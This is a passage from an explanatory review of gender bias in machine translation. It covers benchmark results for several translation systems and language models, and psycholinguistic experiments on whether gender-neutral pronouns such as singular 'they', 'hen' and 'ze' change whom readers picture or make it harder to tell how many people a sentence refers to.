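The near-equal masculine and feminine shares outside Dutch do not show that GPT-4o's associations had weakened, because a model that lists one masculine and one feminine version will produce equal numbers however strongly it associates the job with one gender. EuroLLM could not follow the request, and many of its answers were missing, cut off or in English.

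Dawkins and colleagues saw a similar preference for masculine and feminine forms when they tried Claude 3.7 and ChatGPT by hand. The models used masculine forms when simply asked to translate, and gave both masculine and feminine forms when told to consider gender. They used neutral wording only after being reminded that gender is not binary.

### Translating from Turkish and Basque

In 2023, Ghosh and Caliskan reported that ChatGPT reproduced gender bias and ignored non-gendered pronouns when translating between English and six languages with relatively little training data, including Bengali. More recent tests have covered newer models and target languages with grammatical gender.

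*WinoTR*, which Albayrak presented at the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies (GITT 2026)*, adapts WinoMT into 4,752 Turkish sentences. A third have no gender cue. The others refer to a person as "adam" (man) or "kadın" (woman), which either fits or contradicts the stereotype of the person's occupation. Google Translate (May 2025), DeepL (June 2025) and GPT-4o (July 2025) translated all the sentences into German and Spanish.

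Without a cue, 62.9 percent of the translations matched the stereotype. Much of that reflects a masculine default, since a system that wrote only masculine forms would match 50 percent of the time on an even mix of male- and female-stereotyped occupations. The translations used a feminine form for female-stereotyped occupations only 17.3 percent of the time, and never for editors, tailors or writers.

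To estimate how much the cues mattered, Albayrak used double machine learning, a method that adjusts for other influences on the result. Let *Y* be 1 if a translation matches the stereotype and 0 if it does not. *D* is 1 for a cue that fits the stereotype and 0 for one that contradicts it. *X* stands for the occupation and its position in the sentence, the sentence length, the target language and the translation system. A statistical model *g* predicts *Y* from *D* and *X*, and another model *p* predicts the probability that *D* is 1 from *X* alone. The estimated effect is the average over all sentences of

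*g*(1, *X*) − *g*(0, *X*) + *D*[*Y* − *g*(1, *X*)] / *p*(*X*) − (1 − *D*)[*Y* − *g*(0, *X*)] / [1 − *p*(*X*)]

The first two terms give the predicted difference between the two kinds of cue, and the others correct for errors in *g*. Each model makes predictions only for sentences it was not trained on.

The adjusted estimate was 24.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.9. The unadjusted difference was 24.7 points, as 75.4 percent of translations matched the stereotype when the cue fitted it and 50.7 percent did when the cue contradicted it. The adjustment changes little because the two sets of sentences are well balanced.

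Albayrak also compared sentences that had a gender cue with those that had none, and found that the share of stereotypical translations differed by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Albayrak takes this as evidence that bias persists whatever gender signal the source contains. But half the cues fit the stereotype and half contradicted it. Cues that fit raised the share by about 12 points and cues that contradicted lowered it by about 12, so the two effects nearly cancelled out in the average. These shifts show that the systems did use the cues, though far from reliably.

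The exact figures are also uncertain. About 43 percent of the translations could not be reliably labelled for gender, and the program defaulted to masculine in some difficult cases. The cues are weaker than English pronouns, because "the man" in "the man did not like the design" could be someone other than the developer or designer already mentioned.

In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) translated 1,827 Basque sentences into Spanish and French with systems including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Google Translate. They give no date for the translations. They compared the results with July 2025 figures on the gender balance of each job in the Basque Country, so the benchmark reflects the society where the source language is spoken.

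Every system favoured masculine forms. Women make up 96.5 percent of housekeepers in the employment figures, but the systems made housekeepers masculine in Spanish about 24 times as often as those figures would predict. That ratio exaggerates the problem, because even an equal split would be 14 times the predicted rate. Still, nurse was the only occupation that several systems consistently made feminine.

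Murillo and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each occupation's gender balance and the gender each system gave it. In Spanish, this was 0.49 for GPT-5, the highest of any system, 0.39 for Google Translate, 0.26 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers treat a high correlation as better alignment with reality, but it is also a sign of stereotyping, since a system that ignored occupation would have a correlation of about zero. GPT-5 was therefore the most realistic system overall and the one whose choices depended most consistently on occupation.

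### Newer models follow cues but keep the default

In *A Chinese Challenge Set to Assess Gender Bias in Automated Translation*, from the same workshop, Xu, Mendes and Hsu tested eight systems on translating 495 Chinese sentences about 45 occupations into European Portuguese. Written Chinese distinguishes "he" from "she" but does not mark gender on job titles. Google Translate and DeepL translated the sentences on 26 February 2026, and six language models translated them on 1 and 2 March.

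One column of the table shows the share of masculine translations in the 45 sentences without a gender cue. The other shows accuracy on sentences like "I recently got acquainted with an engineer, and she is very meticulous", where the pronoun follows the occupation in a separate clause.

| System | Masculine, no cue | Correctly feminine after "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 82% | 29% |
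| DeepL | 87% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 91% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 62% |
| Ministral 14B | 78% | 91% |

The best language models almost never ignored gender cues, but without cues they used masculine forms as often as the conventional systems did. This masculine default also overrode most female stereotypes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced feminine forms for only five of the 45 occupations, so at least ten of the 15 jobs held mostly by women were translated as masculine. Only two of the 3,960 translations showed both genders, as in "um(a) tripulante" (a crew member).

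A different test suggests much stronger stereotyping. *Gender Bias Evaluation in English-Portuguese Automated Translation Outputs* (Xu and Mendes, 2026) reports how four systems translated 120 WinoMT sentences into Portuguese, looking at the person in each sentence whose gender the English does not specify. Google Translate matched the stereotype for 88 percent of these people, DeepL for 83 percent, ChatGPT-4o for 76 percent and DeepSeek-V3 for 73 percent. Google Translate used masculine forms for all 60 people in male-stereotyped jobs and feminine forms for 46 of the 60 in female-stereotyped jobs. Xu and Mendes do not say when they collected the translations.

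Part of this effect may come from systems misreading the pronoun. In "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because she won the lottery", "she" refers to the mechanic. A system that attached "she" to the clerk would make the clerk feminine, which also matches the stereotype. All 120 sentences have this structure, so the test cannot separate stereotyping from a misread pronoun. The Chinese sentences without a cue contain no pronoun to misread.

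### What instruction tuning changes

In March 2026, *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* reported that instruction tuning, which trains a language model on examples of requests and good responses, reduced the masculine default in English–Italian translation. The researchers replaced "he" and "she" in WinoMT with "they" and measured the share of masculine forms among translations with a detectable gender. This share was 85.3 percent for Llama 2 and 85.6 percent for TowerBase, a version of Llama 2 trained further on translation data. It fell to 75.2 percent for the instruction-tuned TowerInstruct. All three models have 7 billion parameters.

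A follow-up in November 2026 complicates that finding. In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) added three 9-billion-parameter models: Gemma 2 and two translation models built on it, GemmaX2 and TowerPlus. They measured the masculine default and also how often a model correctly translated both the "he" and the "she" version of a sentence. A model that relies on stereotypes can get only one version right. They do not say when they ran the models.

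| Model | Both versions right, Italian | Masculine without a cue, Italian | Both versions right, Spanish | Masculine without a cue, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 13% | 86% | 16% | 86% |
| TowerInstruct | 33% | 76% | 44% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 | 10% | 86% | 20% | 87% |
| GemmaX2 | 43% | 78% | 72% | 73% |
| TowerPlus | 64% | 89% | 87% | 93% |

TowerPlus followed cues best but had the strongest masculine default, stronger than the Gemma 2 model it was built on. The pattern was the same in French and German. A model can therefore use cues better without having a weaker default, so developers who want to reduce both problems have to measure both.

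Manna and colleagues also studied how the translation models override the default. They ranked the models' attention heads, the parts that draw information from other words in the text, by how strongly they attended to "he" or "she" when the model wrote the occupation. They then switched off up to 20 of the highest-ranked heads and measured the probability of masculine and feminine articles, such as Italian "il" and "la". As a control, they switched off random heads.

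Without the top-ranked heads, the models became much worse at producing feminine forms after "she", while masculine forms after "he" hardly changed. This suggests that the models default to masculine forms and that a small group of heads corrects this when the source contains "she". A sentence without a gender cue has nothing to trigger that correction.

Correction can still fail in widely used products. On 26 July 2026, ChatGPT wrote the feminine "la governante" for a housekeeper whom the English sentence calls "he". This single example does not establish an error rate, and the newest models with rates above, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, now have successors.

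### Stereotypes that these tests miss

Manna and colleagues' measure of masculine default leaves out translations with no detectable gender, so it would give the invented system at the start of this section a score of 100 percent for both nurses and engineers. The Turkish and Basque tests also sort translations into masculine and feminine. They can show which gender a system guesses, but not whether it leaves gender out more often for some jobs than for others.

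Systems that write neutrally more often would make that comparison possible. The mBART-50 model that Zahraei and Emami trained to write "one" is such a system, but they do not report its share of neutral translations for each stereotype. Models also produce some neutral translations on mGeNTE, so a breakdown of those results by occupation would be informative.

Even equal shares of neutral translations would not rule out stereotyping, because words not marked for gender can still reflect stereotypes. Dawkins and colleagues found that systems translated "thick" with a word meaning "dumb" when the context suggested a man and "fat" when it suggested a woman. "Modest" became "humble" for a man and "covered" for a woman. If each translation has the same form for men and women, the test counts both as neutral.

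Job titles could vary in the same way. The Turkish "aşçı" can mean a cook or a chef. A system might write "they are a chef" in a story about a restaurant's tough boss and "they are a cook" in one about a caring parent. Both sentences are gender-neutral, so a gender-neutral rewriter would leave them unchanged. A researcher would have to compare word choices as well as pronouns across many matched contexts to detect the difference.

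## Whether neutral wording changes whom readers picture

Readers can supply a gender that a translation leaves out. "They are a doctor" adds no gender to the Turkish original, but a reader may still picture a man, and may picture a woman when reading "they are a nurse". If so, neutral wording would make the translation more accurate but do little to weaken the association between occupations and gender.

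Most of the relevant experiments come from psychology and concern generic "he", as in "If a reader likes this book, he may want to read others". The "he" in a machine translation of "o bir doktor" usually presents one particular doctor as a man instead, so a reader who pictures a man has understood the sentence. Almost any neutral wording should make readers less likely to picture a man, but it is less certain that they would then picture women as often as men.

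### Measuring an imagined gender

People who know that a study is about gender may give the answer they think is fair, so researchers usually use indirect measures of whom readers picture. *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?* (Sczesny, Formanowicz and Moser, 2016) describes six kinds of task. In three, participants complete a sentence, write a story about a character or name a favourite musician, and the researchers count the men and women who appear. In another, participants estimate the proportion of women at an event such as a congress. The last two are timed, because people tend to read a sentence more slowly if it reveals a woman where they expected a man, and to classify "she" faster after a word they associate with women, such as "nurse".

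Lindquist, Renström and Gustafsson Sendén (2018), in *Reducing a Male Bias in Language?*, used photographs. They told participants that the study was about evaluating job candidates and showed them a job advertisement for an estate agent, an occupation with about as many women as men in Sweden. Participants then read a description of one applicant, supposedly written by a professional recruiter, that balanced traits associated with women and with men. The researchers varied only the words used for the applicant, which they assigned at random.

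Finally, participants saw two photographs of women and two of men, in random order, and chose the one they thought showed the applicant. In a pilot, 25 people had rated ten photographs, and the researchers picked four that matched in age, attractiveness and expression, and in which the women looked as feminine as the men looked masculine. If the wording suggested neither gender, about half the participants should have chosen a man.

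### Two-thirds pictured a man

Lindquist and colleagues ran the experiment in Swedish with 417 people, mostly current and former students, and in English with 411 Americans recruited online. They tested ordinary neutral wording, the paired form "he/she" and two newer pronouns, English "ze" and Swedish "hen". The Swedish Academy added "hen" to its glossary in 2015, where it joined "han" (he) and "hon" (she). The effect size in the table is twice the distance from an even split, so it is 0 if half the participants chose a man and 1 if everyone chose the same gender.

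| Language | Wording | People | Chose a man | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | singular "they" | 95 | 68.4% | 0.37 |
| English | "the applicant" | 103 | 62.1% | 0.24 |
| English | "he/she" | 116 | 44.0% | 0.12 |
| English | "ze" | 97 | 49.5% | 0.01 |
| Swedish | "the applicant" | 103 | 67.9% | 0.36 |
| Swedish | "NN" (name unknown) | 103 | 66.9% | 0.34 |
| Swedish | "he/she" | 106 | 50.0% | 0.00 |
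| Swedish | "hen" | 105 | 56.2% | 0.12 |

With "they", "the applicant" and "NN", significantly more than half of participants chose a man. With the paired forms and the new pronouns, the share who chose a man did not differ significantly from half, although the researchers had expected "he/she" to favour men as well.

They did not test "he" alone. Since the text describes a single applicant, nearly everyone who read "he" would presumably have chosen a man. Replacing "he" with "they" would then reduce the share who picture a man from nearly all to about two-thirds. That is a large change, but readers who picture a man would still outnumber those who picture a woman by more than two to one.

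Lindquist and colleagues conclude that new pronouns eliminate the male bias. In English, the gap between "they" and "ze" is 18.9 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.684 × 0.316 / 95 + 0.495 × 0.505 / 97) ≈ 0.070

The gap is 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The Swedish evidence is weaker, because the 11.7-point difference between "hen" and "the applicant" has a standard error of 6.7 and is not significant at the usual level. The result for "hen" is also compatible with a true share of men as high as about 66 percent.

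An even split can also have more than one cause. Only about 39 percent of the Americans who answered a question about "ze" had come across it. Lindquist and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar pronoun may make people think about gender more actively. But readers who didn't know what "ze" meant might have picked a photograph at random, which would also produce a nearly even split.

Other results do not fully match these. *Beyond She and He* (Jäggi, Gygax and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people read about scholarship applicants called "they" and chose from a wider range of photographs, including people who looked neither typically masculine nor typically feminine. The choices did not differ significantly from an equal distribution. The range of photographs may explain part of the difference, since Lindquist and colleagues gave people no way to indicate that they had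 pictured a non-binary person, or nobody in particular.

The evidence on paired forms is mixed too. Lindquist and colleagues cite an earlier Swedish study in which "he/she" still produced a bias towards men, and the systematic review *What do they mean?* counts "he or she" among the masculine-biased options.

### Generic "he" against "they"

Sczesny and colleagues found that masculine generics make people think of men more than women in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Spanish, in many kinds of task. They take this range of tasks and languages as evidence that the effect is real. According to Jäggi and colleagues, both neutral and paired forms reduce this male bias. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on how much of it remains with singular "they".

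The effect of "he" may also have changed with usage. In two experiments fifteen years apart, Noll, Lowry and Bryant showed people "he" or "they", then measured how those people processed masculine and feminine words. Verhaegen, Van Hoof and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of Dutch gender-neutral pronouns on perceived text quality*, read the results as a sign that "he" may have stopped working as a true generic while singular "they" became more common. If so, older experiments may understate the difference that "they" makes today.

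Dutch experiments have produced several null results. Redl and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they read sentences such as "Everyone was brushing his teeth", followed by one about Daphne or Robert. If "his" made readers expect men, they should have slowed down when the second sentence was about Daphne. The first experiment, in 2018, found no such slowdown. *The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun* (Redl, Frank and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea again with 120 people and found a male bias only among men, and only for activities without a gender stereotype. The bias did not appear when other participants only judged whether the second sentence was a sensible continuation.

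In *Masculine generic pronouns as a gender cue in generic statements* (Redl, Szuba and colleagues, 2022), 84 people read general statements about musicians with perfect pitch and similar groups. The Dutch "his" again led only men to expect a man, and only when it followed "someone" rather than "everyone". In a further experiment with "hij" (he), both women and men showed the bias.

These results suggest that replacing a generic "his" in a sentence about everyone may do little to change whom some readers picture. They are weaker evidence about machine translation, where the guessed pronoun usually refers to one person. The bias was also more consistent in the singular, which is closer to "o bir doktor".

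Masculine pronouns can affect more than whom readers picture. Sczesny and colleagues describe a mock job interview in which women felt they belonged less when the interviewer used "he" rather than "he or she" or "one". In another experiment, people read a text titled either "Psychologist and his work" or "Psychologist and their work" and recalled it two days later. Men remembered more when the title used "his", and women when it used "their". Neither result depends on what readers pictured, so neutral wording could benefit women even if readers still imagine men.

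### Swedish "hen" and political attitudes

*Language influences mass opinion toward gender and LGBT equality* (Tavits and Pérez, 2019) tested whether a pronoun also affects how people think about somebody else. Swedish adults saw a drawing of an androgynous figure walking a dog. Viewers rated the figure 2.90 on average on a scale from 1 (clearly male) to 5 (clearly female). Participants described the scene in three sentences, using a randomly assigned pronoun ("han", "hon" or "hen").

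Participants then continued a story that began with meeting someone who wanted to run for political office, and gave that person a first name. The researchers recorded whether the name was male. Afterwards, participants answered questions about women in politics and about gay and transgender people.

In a third, simpler experiment, participants listed the first names they thought of when they heard one of the three pronouns. The table shows how much "hen" and "hon", compared with "han", raised the tendency to give a non-male name, with standard errors in brackets.

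| Experiment | People | "Hen" | "Hon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: describe the figure, then name a politician | 315 | 0.36 (0.18) | 0.47 (0.18) |
| 2: the same, larger sample | 1,840 | 0.25 (0.08) | 0.59 (0.07) |
| 3: names that the pronoun brings to mind | 1,238 | 1.79 (0.13) | 3.39 (0.15) |

These numbers are coefficients from a probit model, which converts them into probabilities:

P(name is not male) = Φ(*a* + *b*)

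Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *a* sets the starting level for "han" and *b* is the coefficient in the table. If half of the "han" group had chosen a non-male name, the share would rise to about 60 percent for "hen" (coefficient 0.25) and 72 percent for "hon" (0.59).

In the third experiment, *a* was −1.84 for people without a time limit. That gives about 3 percent for "han", 48 percent for "hen" and 94 percent for "hon". So "hen" brought many more women and unisex names to mind than "han" did. Among the names for "hen", 32 percent were unisex, 24 percent male and 17 percent female, so some male bias remained even with a pronoun that Swedes knew well.

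Half of the participants in this experiment had only 15 seconds to answer. The time limit did not change the effect of the pronouns, which makes it less likely that people were deliberately giving socially acceptable answers.

The first two experiments support a stronger claim. A pronoun in one passage can apparently influence whom people imagine in the next, since the politician had nothing to do with the dog walker. But the participants had to write the pronoun several times, which probably holds their attention more than reading it in a translation. The feminine pronoun also had more than twice the effect of "hen" in the larger sample. Stating a feminine gender may therefore make readers think of women more effectively than leaving gender out.

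The evidence on attitudes is weaker. In the second experiment, people who gave the politician a name that was not male also had warmer feelings toward gay and transgender people, with a coefficient of 0.29 standard deviations. Multiplying the two steps gives a rough estimate of how much "hen" changed those feelings by way of the name:

0.25 × 0.29 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

For the preference for women in politics, the same calculation gives less than one point on a 100-point scale. Even these small effects depend on the assumption that the names influenced attitudes. The researchers assigned the pronouns at random but not the names, and someone who already supports women in politics may be more likely to imagine a female candidate. Participants also answered all the questions within minutes of the writing task.

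In *Language influences public attitudes toward gender equality* (2019), Pérez and Tavits randomly assigned 1,200 people who spoke both Estonian and Russian to be interviewed in one of the two languages. People expressed more support for gender equality in Estonian, which is genderless, than in Russian, which has grammatical gender. The effect appeared to weaken when the interview reminded people of social norms. This suggests that language influences which opinions come to mind in an interview, but perhaps not the beliefs behind them.

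Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *The face of "hen"*, the final report of a Swedish research project, found no sign that the new pronoun put readers off the person described. Participants did not attribute more negative traits to people called "hen" or find them less attractive.

### Why "person" can still suggest a man

Neutral translations often use words such as "person", "people" or "individual". These contain no masculine pronoun or ending, so any male bias must come from somewhere else. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) looked for this bias in the way people write.

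They used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the contexts in which a word occurs. To measure how similarly writers use two words, they calculated the cosine of the angle between the words' embeddings:

similarity(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Bailey and colleagues compared 30 words for people with 36 words for men and 38 for women, using embeddings from more than 630 billion words of web text. The words for people were more similar to the words for men than to the words for women, with an effect size of *d* = 0.47, conventionally a medium effect. The difference in similarity score was only 0.017, on a measure where "scientist" and "researcher" score 0.77 and "scientist" and "instead" score 0.04.

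Generic "he" could not explain the result, which held when the researchers removed masculine generics from the list. Word frequency could not explain it either, since words for men were not significantly more common than words for women. The researchers found the same pattern with a different set of embeddings and in medical text.

Writers used words for women in contexts more like those of stereotypically female traits, such as "compassionate", than those of stereotypically male traits, such as "brave". They used words for men in contexts about equally similar to those of both kinds of trait. A reader with similar associations might picture a man by default and a woman mainly when the description fits a stereotype of women. That would resemble how some translation systems used masculine forms for most occupations and feminine forms for a few, such as nurse.

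Bailey and colleagues studied texts, not readers, so their effect size cannot be converted into a share of people who picture a man. But experiments with readers point in the same direction. In one that Jäggi and colleagues describe, people read about a person in Finnish or Turkish and then chose a picture, mostly of a man.

If Turkish readers of "o bir doktor" tend to picture a man, an English reader who pictures one after reading "they are a doctor" has had much the same experience. The neutral translation keeps the doctor's gender unspecified, as the source does, but doesn't change the assumptions readers bring to it. Someone who wants translation to correct those assumptions is asking for more than equivalence, and a paired form would probably help more than a neutral one.

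*Neutral is not fair enough* (Spinelli, Chevrot and Varnet, 2023) compared French neutral nouns such as "l'enfant" (the child) with contracted forms that show both genders, such as "un·e enfant" (a child). The researchers measured how quickly and accurately people judged whether one sentence could follow another. They concluded that neutral nouns do not fully balance the genders readers picture. The few other French experiments on neutral nouns indicate that they weaken the male bias of masculine forms, so neutral nouns may reduce this bias without removing it.

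### Most experiments measure a default, not a stereotype

Lindquist and colleagues chose estate agents because the occupation has no strong association with either gender, so their experiment measures the readers' equivalent of a masculine default. It cannot show what happens with nurses or engineers, about whom readers also have gender stereotypes.

Sczesny and colleagues report that English readers associate many gender-neutral job titles with women or men because they know who usually does those jobs. Changing "he is an engineer" to "they are an engineer" removes the statement that the engineer is a man but keeps the job title. "They are a nurse" will probably still make many readers think of a woman.

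To test whether neutral wording reduces stereotyping in readers, a researcher would have to measure how much the share of readers who picture a man differs between occupations, and compare that gap across wordings. In an invented example, 80 percent of readers picture a man for "they are an engineer" and 20 percent do for "they are a nurse". Averaging the two occupations gives an even split, which would show no male bias and hide the 60-point gap between them.

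Sczesny and colleagues argue that mental images will become more balanced as women and men take on the same roles. Neutral wording may help by encouraging people to apply for jobs. In one experiment they describe, women were more interested in a job when its title did not end in "-man". But that evidence concerns job advertisements, not translations about people who already have the job.

### Dutch and French pronouns in longer texts

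Sofie Decock's group at Ghent University studies whether readers understand and like texts with new pronouns. The group distinguishes generic use, which refers to anyone, from use for a specific non-binary person. A machine translation that leaves gender open is closer to generic use, although it often refers to a specific person whose gender the reader doesn't know.

To test generic use, Verhaegen and colleagues had 500 Dutch-speaking Belgians, weighted to be representative in age, gender and education, read a company's guidelines on remote work. The text referred to the employee with masculine pronouns, plural forms, a combination such as "zij/hij/die" (she/he/they), or one of two sets of neutral pronouns. Both sets used "die" as the subject, but one used "hen" and "hun" for the other forms and the other used "die" and "diens".

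The choice of pronoun made no significant difference to how well people remembered the text, how difficult they found it or how much they liked it. That is reassuring for neutral wording, though few readers seem to have noticed the pronouns. Only 22 to 25 percent of those who read the neutral pronouns, and 19 percent of those who read the masculine ones, could later identify which ones the text had used.

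In a second experiment with Belgian and Dutch readers, the pronoun set with "diens" appeared to make the text less appealing, even to young, highly educated people who knew the pronouns. Verhaegen and colleagues consider plural forms a workable alternative. In their first experiment, 30 percent of participants agreed that Dutch needs a neutral pronoun for people in general, and 24 percent agreed that it needs one for non-binary people.

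In *The Comprehensibility and Appreciation of Non-Binary Pronouns in Newspaper Reporting*, Decock, Van Hoof and colleagues (2024) attributed readers' dislike of an unexplained "hen" for a non-binary person mainly to its awkwardness. But in the employee guidelines, an explanation made one of the neutral pronoun sets seem more awkward. Readers may welcome an explanation that tells them something about a person, but find one intrusive in a text that isn't about a specific person.

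French readers had more trouble. Jäggi and colleagues describe a study that used the same method to test "iel", a blend of "il" (he) and "elle" (she), and the rarer "al". About 71 percent of participants knew "iel" and 6 percent knew "al". Readers rated the text with "iel" as harder to understand and less appealing than one that repeated the person's name. They remembered its content just as well, but "al" impaired their memory.

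These outcomes do not show whom readers pictured. In a keynote at the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies (GITT 2026)*, Decock presented surveys in Dutch, French and Norwegian that also covered mental images of gender, but the published abstract gives no figures. In a Swedish experiment that Jäggi and colleagues describe, people read about a mobile phone user called "hen" and then described the user in their own words. About 28 percent described someone who could be a woman, a man or a non-binary person, while 32 percent mentioned only women and men. The researchers collected these answers before "hen" was officially adopted, so Swedes may respond differently now.

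### From short experiments to translated text

In most of these experiments, participants read text that researchers had written for the study. Verhaegen and colleagues mention one study that used a real translation. Vos and Nutters gave Dutch readers an excerpt from Bernardine Evaristo's novel *Girl, Woman, Other* with either "hen" or "die" for a non-binary character, and the readers had no clear preference. The study of Dutch subtitles for *Sex Education* asked viewers how suitable the pronouns were for a character they knew to be non-binary. Neither study tested whether neutral wording changes the gender that readers assign to a doctor or nurse.

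Machine output could weaken the effect of neutral wording if it switches from "they" to "he" partway through a text, because a single "he" is enough for readers to conclude that the person is a man. A name, a photograph or a mention of someone's wife can also lead readers to picture a man or a woman before the pronoun has any influence.

Repetition could also make the effect stronger than a short experiment suggests. Someone who uses a translation service every day may read hundreds of sentences in which engineers are "he" and nurses are "she". Sczesny and colleagues call for more research on everyday language, because most of the evidence comes from brief experiments. To find out whether neutral translations change lasting beliefs, researchers would need to give people different versions over weeks or months, then measure their gender associations with occupations that did not appear in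 the translations.

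## When a neutral translation misleads the reader

A translation that leaves a person's gender open can still give the reader a false impression. Readers may think "they" refers to several people, or take it as a sign that someone is non-binary. A rewriter may delete a gender that the source stated. A translation may also call a woman "they" although everyone she knows calls her "she".

### Who was late?

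In "The doctor told the nurse that they were late", the verb doesn't show how many people were late, because singular "they" also takes "were". The table compares the possible readings with those of "she was late".

| Who was late | "They were late" | "She was late" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor | Possible | Possible if the doctor is a woman |
| The nurse | Possible | Possible if the nurse is a woman |
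| The doctor and the nurse | Possible | Impossible |
| One other person mentioned earlier | Possible | Possible if that person is a woman |
| Several other people, or things such as test results | Possible | Impossible |

The ambiguity grows quickly as a sentence mentions more people. With *n* people, "they" can refer to any one of them or any group of them, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 readings. That is 3 readings for two people, 7 for three and 15 for four. "She" has at most *n* readings. Context usually rules out most of these, but a reader has more to rule out with "they".

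Turkish uses "o" for one person and "onlar" for several, but English "they" can mean either. Translating "o" as "they" therefore leaves the gender unspecified, as in the Turkish, but loses the information that the pronoun refers to one person.

"She" can mislead too, and readers are less likely to notice. If a system writes "she" because it associates nurses with women, readers who share that association will conclude that the nurse was late, even if the source refers to the doctor. With "they", readers can at least see that the sentence is unclear.

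If the source makes clear who a pronoun refers to, a translator can repeat the noun, as in "The doctor told the nurse that the doctor was late", which is clumsy but unambiguous. The reflexive "themself" also shows number, because it can only be singular. However, Vanmassenhove and colleagues' rewriter always uses "themselves", following the American Psychological Association's style guide.

### How often readers see more than one person

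In *Singular "they" Exposure Increases Singular Interpretations in Ambiguous Pronouns*, Kesan and Arnold (2025) tested sentences much like the one about the doctor and nurse. In one, a gardener shows a man some new snapdragons, "and then they decided to wash up". The 81 participants, all students at an American university, chose whether the gardener, the man or both washed up.

The study mixed these ambiguous sentences with others in which "they" clearly referred to one person or to several. One group read sentences with a singular "they", such as "The cyclist walked into the store, and then they bought some milk". The other group read the same sentences about "the cyclists". In the ambiguous sentences, the first group chose a single person 44 percent of the time and the second group 33 percent.

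The sentences have no right answer, so these are not error rates. But if they had been translations of sentences about one person, readers would have wrongly thought they were about more than one 56 to 67 percent of the time. The activities may have encouraged plural answers, since two people who have been looking at flowers could easily both wash up.

The risk is much smaller when a text mentions only one person. Arnold, Mayo and Dong (2021), in *My pronouns are they/them*, introduced participants to Alex, who uses "they", Liz, who uses "she", and Will, who uses "he". The researchers told some participants these pronouns and let the others work them out from practice stories. Participants then read stories such as "Alex went running with Liz. They fell down" and chose who fell down. The table shows how often participants chose Alex alone, with a range where more than one experiment tested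 the condition.

| People in the story | Pronouns announced | Pronouns not announced |
|---|---|---|
| Only Alex | 99% | 98% |
| Alex, then Liz or Will | 37–50% | 11–22% |
| Liz or Will, then Alex | 30–31% | 1–10% |

These figures include only participants who had understood "they" as singular in every practice story about Alex. Among the 90 people who did not hear about the pronouns, 24 gave at least one plural answer during practice, and nine always did, although Alex was the only person in those stories. Participants understood "he" and "she" as singular at least 99.6 percent of the time during practice. "They are a doctor" should therefore be clear to most readers, but not all, when nobody else is in the text.

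How quickly people read singular "they" depends on the person it describes. Arnold and colleagues cite experiments in which people understood it as quickly as "he" or "she" after a word such as "runner", but were slower with "mechanic" than with "cyclist", because readers assume a mechanic is a man. Neutral wording may take the most effort to read when the occupation has a strong gender stereotype, which is also when a translation system is most likely to guess the gender.

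People more often take "they" to mean one person after hearing it used that way. In *People Adapt to Personal Singular They Through Exposure* (Ye and Arnold, 2026), students heard 24 stories in which "they" always meant Alex or always meant two people, along with ambiguous ones. In the two experiments, they chose Alex alone in 27 and 29 percent of ambiguous cases after plural stories, and in 53 and 48 percent after singular stories. They were also quicker to choose the meaning they had been hearing. Regular readers of neutral translations might adapt in the same way, but the experiments lasted only one session, and even after singular stories about half the answers were plural.

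Ordinary text usually provides more help than these short stories. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026), 73 people classified uses of "they" in Reddit comments as plural, generic (as in "any expert worth their salt") or referring to a specific person. The 20 Hartmann selected for good performance were right 78.5 percent of the time. Some of their mistakes came from confusing generic with specific uses or from unclear instructions about words like "everyone", so not every mistake was about whether "they" was singular or plural.

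Hartmann estimates that the same people would be correct about 92 percent of the time on a natural mix of comments, in which most uses of "they" are plural. That figure is probably too high for neutral translations, which use singular "they" far more often. The study also left out comments in which nobody could tell what "they" meant.

### What miscounting can cost

News reports describe asylum applications that failed because a system had translated "I" as "we", which made one applicant look like several. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) cites these cases and tests whether readers of a translation can tell how many people it describes. Four language models translated 360 short English passages, each about one person, into Arabic, Russian and Romanian. Native speakers then counted the people in the translations.

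Readers counted the people in a translated text correctly in 69 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model and language. One common reason for counting too many was that the translation changed gender partway through. If an architect thinks about "her" day and then discusses "his" career, readers assume there are two people. Automatic quality scores did not reflect the problem. EuroLLM 22B had the highest scores in all three languages, but readers counted correctly in only 77 to 81 percent of its translations, compared with 87 to 89 percent for Gemma 3 12B.

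Mohammed and colleagues did not test singular "they", so their experiment provides no direct evidence about the pronoun's ambiguity. It shows that guessing genders can also make one person look like two. Neutral wording throughout would remove that cause of miscounting. Neutralising only some sentences might not, because a switch from "she" to "they" could also suggest a second person or a group.

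### When neutral wording removes a stated gender

A rewriter that processes one sentence at a time can lose a gender that the previous sentence made clear. In Turkish, "Annem cerrah. Geceleri çalışıyor" means "My mother is a surgeon. She works nights." The second sentence has no gender cue of its own, so a system might translate it as "They work nights". Readers would then think the sentence was about surgeons in general.

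The cue can also be in the same sentence but disappear in translation. Rarrick and colleagues give the example "O, gerçek bir bilim adamıdır", translated as "He is a scholar to the core", and interpret "bilim adamı" as a male scholar. "Scholar" has no gender in English, so only "he" conveys that the person is a man. A rewriter that has only the English would change "he" to "they" and lose that information.

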